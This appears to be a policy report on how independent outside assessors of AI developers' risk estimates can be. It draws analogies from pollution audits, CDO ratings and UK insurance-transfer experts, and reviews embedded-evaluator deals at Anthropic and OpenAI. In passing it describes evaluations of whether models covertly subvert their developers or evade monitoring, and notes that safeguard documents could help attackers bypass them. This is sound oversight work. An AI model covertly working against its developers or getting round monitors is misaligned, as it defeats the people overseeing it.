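There is no separate evidence on the effect of who selects the auditor or where the money comes from, the two questions most relevant to a developer's consultants. Duflo and colleagues instead offer a persuasive argument that their experiment doesn't test. They argue that if auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If they were checked but not assigned to plants, they would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, which attracts clients. And in their view, an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will still skip it.

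The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

Credit rating agencies are more like risk modellers than pollution auditors are, because they forecast defaults that may not happen for years. If a pollution auditor invents a reading, someone else can check it the following week. Rating agencies also combine a formal model with judgement, so a researcher who can see both can examine whether the judgement raises or lowers the ratings.

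Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this for 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of debt such as mortgages and corporate loans. The issuer divides each pool into layers called tranches. Losses reduce the lowest tranche first, so the top one can get the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the debts in the pool are risky. Issuers wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors would accept a lower return on it.

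Griffin and Tang (2009), a draft of the study, reports that the bank arranging a CDO had free access to the rating agency's software, so it usually knew the likely model result before asking for a rating. If the two sides could not agree on assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency. Deals often could not go ahead without a particular rating.

The authors had data from one of the three major rating agencies, including the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA under the agency's model. They built a simple simulation from the same information about the debts. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, which suggests that the model was fairly standard. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the share the agency actually approved was only 0.49.

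The agency's analysts had moved the figure upwards in 84% of cases. The average adjustment, including the downward ones, added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share, or about $60 million of AAA securities in a CDO worth $500 million. The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable:

| CDOs grouped by the model's AAA share | Model | Adjustment | AAA share issued |
|---|---|---|---|
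| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency also departed from its rules in a second way. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued up to March 2007 met its published AAA standard for the chance of default, and most met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. The paper calculates that if the agency had followed its rules in both respects, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB, several grades lower, and would have been worth about 20% less.

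### Whether the adjustments were bias

No model captures everything, so a rating committee's job sometimes includes adjusting its model's result. Griffin and Tang therefore checked whether legitimate reasons for adjustments, such as an experienced manager, insurance, or extra collateral, explained the pattern, and found that they did not. They can't exclude a good reason that was missing from their data.

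Random errors in the model's results might also explain some of the pattern, because a sensible committee would tend to correct them by raising the lowest results and cutting the highest. But the agency raised the lowest by nearly 27 points and left the highest roughly unchanged. A committee that honestly thought its model too strict could still have made these adjustments, although it would then be odd to keep using the model.

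The later downgrades count against that honest belief, because a justified adjustment should not predict downgrades. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agencies themselves decide on downgrades. If they went back to relying on their models after the crash, the CDOs with the largest adjustments would have been downgraded most even if their losses were the same as the others'. Actual defaults would be a better test. The downgrades also came mostly from a single financial crisis, so the 916 CDOs provide far fewer than 916 independent tests.

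A different objection is that the models themselves were bad. In *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2016) calculate that better assumptions about how defaults occur together, with adequate data, would have reduced the share of debt that the models allowed to be rated AAA by 13% on average. That gap helps predict downgrades. Even an agency with no conflict of interest would have rated too much debt AAA if it had followed such a model faithfully.

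The biggest gap is that issuers paid for all of these ratings, so the study has no comparison group in which someone else paid. It shows that judgement mostly favoured the client, but not that payment was the reason. Other research makes payment or competition a more likely explanation:

- Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions of an agency's ratings group with those of its surveillance group, which monitored deals after issue. CDOs that had received more favourable assumptions from the ratings group were more likely to suffer downgrades. Changes in the collateral, delays between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the differences.
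- Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, find that agencies adjusted upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.
- Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

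Comparing the two groups is useful because both worked for the same agency. The staff who dealt with new business made more generous assumptions than the surveillance group. This resembles the pattern in Gujarat, where the same firm reported differently under different rules. But nobody assigned CDOs to the two groups at random, and the surveillance group made its assumptions later, when it may have known more.

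According to Griffin and Tang, US regulators examined over two million emails and found little direct evidence of mishandling beyond a few embarrassing messages. An analyst who gives the client the benefit of the doubt each time can produce a large bias without lying or writing anything incriminating.

### The independent expert in British insurance transfers

British law tries to make the assessor of an insurance transfer trustworthy even though the insurers pay. An insurer can move a block of policies to another company without each customer's consent if the High Court approves. The application must include a report by an independent expert, usually an actuary. The two insurers normally propose and pay the expert, but a regulator has to approve the choice and the form of the report. The expert's duty to the court is supposed to come before any duty to the insurers.

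The arrangement is old. *Prudential Assurance Company Ltd and Rothesay Life Plc, Re* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment, traces court approval of life insurance transfers to an 1870 law passed after the Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed. Parliament added the independent actuary's report in 1909.

The expert has to compare the customers' position with and without the transfer, mainly to judge whether it would make their benefits materially less secure. The expert also considers standards of service. Much of the evidence comes from the insurers, including their balance sheets and their plans for restoring capital after a bad year. In the Prudential case, the company showed the expert its capital policy but kept it confidential from customers, who had to rely on his judgment that it was satisfactory.

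The expert is still better placed than a consultant who sees only what an AI developer sends. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' finances, monitors both companies whether or not they are planning a transfer, and it reaches its own view of the scheme. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, does the same. An insurer that misled the expert would have to give its regulators the same false information or risk being caught.

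### Prudential and Rothesay

In March 2018, Prudential agreed to transfer about 370,000 annuities, which pay customers an income for life, to Rothesay, a specialist insurer founded in 2007. The independent expert who assessed the transfer was Nick Dumbreck of the consultancy Milliman. On its first page, Dumbreck (2019), *The Part VII transfer of non-profit annuity business*, is labelled both a "Milliman Client Report" and "The report of the Independent Expert". He concluded that the transfer would have no material adverse effect on customers, and neither regulator objected.

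About 1,000 customers objected to Prudential's plan to transfer their annuities to another insurer. They had chosen Prudential for its age and reputation, and an annuity customer can't switch provider later. In the High Court's *Prudential Assurance Company Ltd, Re* (2019), Mr Justice Snowden refused to approve the transfer. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Part VII judgment puts life-transfers in the spotlight* (2019) says this was probably the first time a court had refused a scheme that both the expert reviewing it and the regulators had passed.

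Snowden did not accuse Dumbreck of bias or find an error in his figures. By the standard measure, Rothesay's capital was 180% of the regulatory requirement and Prudential's was 140%. Dumbreck calculated that if Rothesay's ratio were 130%, the bottom of its target range, the firm would have a 99.96% chance of having enough assets to cover its obligations a year later. At 100%, the chance would be 99.5%.

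Snowden was concerned that annuities last for decades. If Rothesay began every year at 130% and the years were independent, the chance of at least one shortfall in thirty years would be about 1.2%. At 100%, it would be about 14%. Snowden thought that Prudential's wealthy group would probably rescue it after a shortfall, whereas Rothesay's investors might not rescue Rothesay.

The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in December 2020. It held that he had misunderstood the one-year figures, because regulators would keep applying the same test every year and could make Rothesay restore its capital. It also held that a parent company's voluntary support was irrelevant, since a parent could withhold the money or sell the insurer, and Prudential had left its old parent group by then. The court said he should have given no weight to customers' reasons for choosing Prudential, and it sent the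 application back for a different judge to decide.

The appeal judges also said that a court must examine the expert's report for errors, omissions and defective reasoning, and may ask questions. If it finds none of these defects, it must give "full weight" to the views of the expert and the regulators, and needs significant and appropriate reasons to depart from them. Judges should not substitute their own expertise on financial and actuarial questions. The law firm DLA Piper (2020) concluded that insurers could expect approval if they had a favourable report and the regulators did not object.

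The court's deference is sensible for a judge who isn't an actuary, but it makes the choice of expert more important. A judge can notice a missing step in an argument, but is much less likely to notice that a competent actuary has resolved twenty doubtful points in the insurers' favour. The CDO ratings seem to have gone wrong in this way. The regulators are better placed to catch such choices, but they and Dumbreck both relied heavily on Solvency II, the European rules on insurers' capital. If those rules understated a risk to annuity companies, Dumbreck and the regulators could have made the same error.

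After the 2019 refusal, Rothesay Life pointed out in *Judgement on proposed transfer of annuity business from Prudential* that the expert "appointed to report to the High Court" had found no material harm. The company could cite him more convincingly than a developer can cite a consultant, because a regulator had approved him and objectors could challenge his conclusions in court.

### Selection, payment, checking and duty

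| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the work | What the assessor owes, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The board, rarely in practice | An accurate report to the board |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The same, with a bonus for accuracy in year two |
| CDO ratings | The issuer's bank | The issuer | The agency's own surveillance group, after issue | A rating that meets the agency's published standards |
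| British insurance transfers | Usually the insurers, with a regulator's approval | Usually the insurers | Regulators, objectors and the court | An honest opinion to the court |

Only the Gujarat study provides causal evidence, and only for the reforms as a package. Auditors under the old rules misreported on a large scale despite a formal duty to report accurately and severe penalties on paper, so such a duty evidently needs someone to enforce it. The evidence on CDOs is correlational. It shows that adjustments favoured issuers and preceded downgrades, but not why.

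The case for the British system rests on its design, because no one has compared the forecasts of court-approved experts with those of ordinary consultants. Insurers fail so rarely that the comparison might take generations. The Court of Appeal remarked that refusals are rare, which could mean that experts and regulators stop bad schemes early, or that they are too easily satisfied.

### A market with few qualified assessors

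Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Measuring wastewater is also routine work, whereas very few organisations can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Several of those already work with developers. SecureBio writes some of Anthropic's tests, and Deloitte sells services built on Claude. After excluding groups with such ties, a lottery might have only one or two groups to choose from.

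An outside body could still choose the assessor and prevent the developer from dismissing it. This would remove the threat of losing the client, even if there were only one candidate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an assessor needs time to learn the client's business. That applies to AI, where METR's later reviews of Anthropic used information from its earlier ones. Central payment is possible with any number of assessors, and some proposals for AI auditors include rules on payment.

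Developers may be able to pressure assessors even when assessors are scarce and hard to replace. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but banks could still play rating agencies off against each other when there were only three major ones. Developers can also publish without any outside assessment, an option that CDO issuers often lacked.

Back-checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat, where a 20% chance per reading meant that most auditors could expect some checks each season. If a developer published three risk reports a year and each had a 20% chance of being checked, there would be a 51% chance of no checks that year. With so few reports, it would be better to check part of every one, for example by having a second firm regrade a sample of the answers in an uplift trial. The second firm should not be hoping to take over the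 first one's contract, and a firm without that hope is hard to find in a small field.

Paying assessors for accuracy is the hardest measure to apply to AI risk modelling, because no back-check can reveal the true probability of a catastrophe. A bonus for agreeing with a second assessor would encourage both to guess the consensus rather than report their own estimates. A developer or regulator could instead reward accuracy on parts of the work that someone can verify, such as a forecast of the next model's score on a test.

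The ratings research suggests a measure that needs no additional assessors. A developer that uses a quantitative model could publish the model's result next to its final estimate and explain any difference. If the developer adjusted the result downward in five reports out of six, readers would have reason to be suspicious, even if each explanation sounded fine. Readers could not have made this comparison for Anthropic's February rating of "very low", because the rating was not based on a published quantitative model.

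The British system is probably the easiest to copy where experts are scarce, because each case needs only one expert whom a regulator will approve. But scarcity also makes it more likely that the same expert will be used again. Dumbreck had already been the expert on an earlier transfer of annuities to Rothesay, from Scottish Equitable in 2017. Nothing suggests that this affected his judgement, and his knowledge of the company must have been useful, but an expert who may be nominated again has some reason to stay acceptable to the insurers. The PRA could compare his report with its own records of Rothesay's finances. An AI regulator without similar records could approve an expert's qualifications but would have little to check the conclusions against.

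## Rules proposed and adopted for outside assessors of AI developers

A contract between an AI developer and its outside assessor usually settles what the assessor may see, who pays, and what the assessor may publish. AI has no regulator that approves the assessor and already holds the developer's records, as British insurance does. An industry body, a large group of researchers and a forum of evaluators have all proposed rules for these contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Both companies' first arrangements fall short of the strictest proposal, Anthropic's because it chose an assessor with a large commercial interest in its products, and OpenAI's because it restricted which of its employees the assessors could talk to.

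### Three sets of proposed rules

The Frontier Model Forum, which its member developers fund, leaves most decisions to the developer. It wants outside assessors to test models by new methods, lend the developer expertise, and examine the developer's own tests and reasoning, which it calls confirmation. For example, a developer might test its model on the laboratory steps that experts consider the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. The assessor would check whether the questions concern those steps and are hard enough. The Forum thinks confirmation is most useful early, while the developer can still change the test. An early reviewer of Anthropic's uplift trial could have asked for a second person to grade the plans before grading began.

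The Forum describes what its members do or have considered, and doesn't present this as a standard. Developers choose when to bring in an assessor and how deeply the assessor looks. The Forum accepts that "sufficiently independent" employees of the developer can carry out some of the open-ended testing. Its principles cover rigour, expertise, access and security, but not who should pay the assessor or what other business the assessor may have with the developer.

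*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to financial auditing. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge the whole company's practices against regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. They would disclose their financial relationships with developers. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

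Several of the paper's nearly fifty authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and so could benefit from a larger role for auditors. But the proposed rules would also constrain these organizations, and not every author endorsed every claim.

The strictest rules are in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than a hundred people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It would exclude any evaluator that a developer owns or governs, or that has "other significant commercial business" with a developer. It would let developers pay evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. It also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

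The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify such conditions, and links to early uses of the standard by METR, SecureBio and Transluce. People from all three organisations signed the letter, and its rule against assessors doing other business with the developers they assess would keep large consultancies out of their field. The rule is still sensible, given that credit rating agencies favoured clients who brought them a lot of work.

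| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The minimum necessary | Deep, in proportion to the assurance sought | The same as senior staff who do comparable work, except for customers' and other third parties' data |
| Payment | Left for later work | Alternatives to payment by the developer "urgently explored" | Never dependent on findings |
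| Other ties | No specific rule | Disclosure and cooling-off periods | No ownership, control or other significant business |
| Publication | Left for later work | Public summary or redacted report, with the full version for the board and sometimes regulators | Evaluator keeps editorial control; temporary redactions on listed grounds only |

An assessor could follow any of these rules without producing its own estimate of the risk. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as checking claims and practices, so an auditor might confirm that a developer's uplift trial took place as described but not estimate how many attacks to expect.

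### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and examines risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

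Auditors would take less on trust at AAL-3, and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out significant deception by the developer. Nobody can yet do audits at either level, and the paper recommends that developers and governments fund research to make them possible. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power and its governance records, and might interview staff.

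METR's reviews of Anthropic would presumably fall near AAL-1, since METR acknowledged taking many of the company's claims in good faith. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers than an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude, because contractor platforms are part of the company but customers don't use them.

An AAL mostly describes how much the auditor had to take on trust from the developer, unlike the accountants' limited and reasonable assurance. Even complete access would leave a risk estimate uncertain, because a developer's records can show how often its safeguards failed but not how many terrorists would try to build a weapon. If an AAL-4 auditor confirmed that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, the estimate of 0.02 attacks a year would still depend on the guess of 0.5 attempts a year.

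The paper also proposes that audit findings expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For instance, a finding about a model would lapse if the developer changed the model's safeguards, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt another review. This would suit AI better than a fixed annual cycle. METR's spring review of Anthropic did not cover the company's newest model even when the review was published.

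### Security reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without safeguards. Documents about the safeguards could help an attacker bypass them. The Frontier Model Forum wants access kept to a minimum, and wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. It also says that a developer may be unable to share the technical infrastructure needed to repeat a test exactly.

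The risk grows with the number of organisations holding the secret. For illustration, suppose each organisation with a copy of the weights has a 1% chance of losing it each year. If four assessors hold copies as well as the developer, the chance of at least one loss rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

Assessors can often avoid this by not taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to part of the audit team on the developer's premises, much as Florida's specialists examine hurricane models at the modellers' offices. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The British defence think tank RUSI has proposed a matrix of kinds of access and risk. Separating kinds of access is useful because an assessor can query a model, or read the results of its training, without being able to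 copy the model.

Even with better security, the rule of minimum access requires someone to decide in advance what an assessor needs, and that person may not know where the problem is. For example, Anthropic is unlikely to have thought in February 2026 that an assessor of its biological classifiers needed records from the contractor platforms, which it had overlooked itself.

Security clearly justifies strict control of the model weights. It gives a developer much less reason to choose which employees an assessor may interview, although those employees may know trade secrets.

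### Pooled funding and rotating assignment

Anthropic has said that money for outside evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In a simple pool, every developer would pay a levy based on its revenue or computing power, and a separate body would use the money to hire assessors. A developer that disliked a report would still owe the levy the following year, so it could not punish the assessor by withholding a fee.

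The pool would need managers whom the developers could not replace. Otherwise the developers could jointly stop funding the toughest assessor, which none of them could do alone. A pool also doesn't settle who chooses the assessor. The Gujarat reform changed both the funding and who made that choice, so we can't tell from it whether a pool would work if developers kept the right to choose.

Rotation would limit how long an assessor could work with the same developer. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports under the old rules, presumably because the plant still chose the next auditor. Rotation is more promising if an outside body chooses the next assessor.

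For example, three qualified assessors could rotate among three developers every two years. After six years, each assessor would have worked with each developer, and its next assignment would not depend on having pleased anyone. But each new team would have to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, just after the previous team had learned it. Keeping half of each team on for an extra year would help. Each assessor would also learn the secrets of three competitors, so the developers would have to trust its confidentiality rules more than they do now.

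Standard contracts could achieve part of this without a pool or rota. If every assessor insisted on the same publication rights, a developer could not avoid them by switching assessors, though it could still look for a friendlier assessor.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly, and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture as the company's first partner. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter the same day.

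Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR had much less access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. The evaluators' access could well include the kind of records that would have revealed the classifier gap.

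The publication terms are much vaguer. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents and give the public a better account of risks, but that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as saying the details are "still being worked out". Until the details are settled, readers can't know whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

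Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will also fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent. Accenture presumably hopes to earn back its investment by evaluating other developers, which the agreement allows. Those developers will see how it treated Anthropic. A reputation for rigour might attract them, but in Gujarat the lenient auditors seem to have won the business.

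Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture. The two companies formed an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to TechInformed, they were also developing products together for finance, healthcare, life sciences and the public sector. They later launched Cyber.AI, a security platform that Accenture promotes to its clients. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by September.

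This conflict of interest is more serious than Deloitte's because Accenture is supposed to assess whole models and, if it does everything Anthropic says embedded evaluators can do, Anthropic's conduct as well. A serious finding could delay a model that Accenture's consultants had promised to clients, or make those clients worry about products they had already bought.

Accenture also has reasons not to favour Anthropic. According to TechInformed, it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. It therefore depends less on Anthropic than a consultancy that sells only Claude would, and its clients would be angry if it hid a fault that later harmed them. But the OpenAI deal also gives Accenture a stake in two rivals, and it may end up evaluating both.

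Accenture plainly fails the AI Evaluator Forum's test, which requires assessors to have no other significant business with the developer. The test would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture, provided that the fee didn't depend on the findings. Much of the criticism was about competence rather than independence. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that some critics mocked the idea that a consultancy was qualified for the job. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' qualifications need to be much more standardised.

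Anthropic's main safeguard is to use several evaluators with different funding sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and others, who would use their own funds. News coverage of the deal with Accenture mentions no barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the Accenture staff who sell Claude, although short articles could have omitted one. Asianet Newsable also reports that Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work, so releases apparently don't have to wait for their approval.

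Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also dispute METR's independence. METR refuses money from AI companies, but they point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Accenture and METR could both have blind spots, but probably not the same ones, so it would help if Anthropic asked them to examine the same question separately and let both publish their answers. If Accenture tests safeguards while METR studies alignment, readers will have no second opinion on either subject.

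### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi).

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods |
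| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Concerns tests made after a model's initial training |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, so it has some control over what it studies as well as how. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it values its independence, but the possibility of a purchase still makes its position as an assessor awkward.

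Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The assessment covers four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around such claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify.

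This method makes developers commit to claims that an outsider can disprove, unlike describing a risk as "very low". Proving the claims right is harder. Suppose Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records of models' internal use and found no attempted subversion. If it could reliably recognise an attempt, it could be about 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than 0.03% of records. With 100 million records, there could still be up to 30,000 attempts. Apollo would need automated searches to narrow the range, and those might miss the best-hidden cases.

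OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. As written, these terms are better than the terms of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, under which Anthropic could veto publication.

The rules on interviews are much tighter. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

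Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring was off for two weeks. If the records show the interruption, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish only that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not what it was. An engineer whom OpenAI had not approved might never raise the matter, knowing that the company would hear about the conversation. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against rumours and honest misunderstandings, but Apollo could also guard against these by labelling a statement as unconfirmed and printing OpenAI's reply next to it.

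In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that this was far from the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

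Mowshowitz thinks the assessors were well chosen and the arrangement is valuable, but he agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right. The assessors will see checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code and monitoring records, which are hard to obtain from outside. They will be much less likely to hear about a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

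OpenAI says the first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four tasks is to estimate how much OpenAI's models help people make biological weapons, so the programme provides no support yet for OpenAI's conclusions on that subject.

### What laws and voluntary agreements cover

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessment could meet that description by confirming that a classifier blocks what OpenAI says it blocks, without judging how likely a catastrophe is.

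The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, addresses risk estimates directly. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must model each serious risk using methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

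Under these two duties, the developer builds the risk model and outsiders test the AI model. Their tests might show that the uplift is ten rather than two, which would be a major correction, but the testing requirement doesn't oblige anyone outside the company to check the assumed number of attempts. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and can't find one may also matter a good deal, because there are so few biosecurity evaluators.

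Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about a developer's risk estimate will depend on the auditor's remit. An audit that only checked compliance with the developer's own safety policy would reveal little about the estimate, but an auditor who could also challenge the policy's thresholds might ask how the company set a limit such as Anthropic's 2.8 for uplift.

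The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A certifier would have had to judge whether the developer had reduced the risks enough, which is closer to assessing the risk itself. The legal protection would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have required any developer to obtain a second estimate.

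The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has an indicator on third-party validation of risk models, which is more relevant here than most of these rules. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. A panel of experts read evidence about each company and graded it in six broad areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Those grades combine many indicators, so readers can't tell from a C+ whether anyone outside the company checked its risk model.

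## How much a dependent estimate should change a reader's mind

Most of these rules would not require a developer to obtain a second risk estimate, and a reader who gets one still has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a developer puts the risk of some attack at 0.02 a year, and an outside modeller working largely from the developer's data gets about the same figure. The agreement should make the reader somewhat more confident in that figure. The reader can use probability theory to calculate how much more, although several of the inputs are guesses.

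### Estimates that go wrong together

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, there are n equally precise estimates, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Together the estimates are worth

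n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

The formula comes from the error variance of an average. If each estimate's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, which keeps falling as n grows. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ². Dividing σ² by this variance gives the formula, and its upper limit is 1/ρ.

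| Correlation of errors | Two estimates are worth | Five are worth | Ten are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a developer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a second estimate would cut that to a factor of about five if its errors were unrelated to the developer's, but only to about nine if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even a hundred outside estimates would give readers less information than one and a quarter independent ones.

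The calculation assumes that no estimate is systematically too high or too low and that the errors are bell-shaped, which is more plausible for risk estimates on a logarithmic scale. It also assumes that the estimates are equally precise, which they often won't be. If the outsider's typical error is twice the developer's and the correlation is 0.5, the best combined estimate gives the outsider's figure no weight. But an outsider who knows more than the developer about terrorist groups may deserve most of the weight on that subject.

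A reader can make a rough guess at the correlation from a list of the shared inputs. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies the number of attempts, the baseline chance of success and the uplift, with typical errors of a factor of two in each of the first two and a factor of five in the uplift. The uplift then accounts for 73% of the error variance on a logarithmic scale. If the modeller estimates attempts and the baseline independently but takes the uplift from the client, their errors have a correlation of 0.73, and the two estimates together are worth 1.16 independent ones. The modeller gains more by running its own uplift study and borrowing the other two inputs, which lowers the correlation to 0.27 and makes the two estimates worth 1.57 independent ones.

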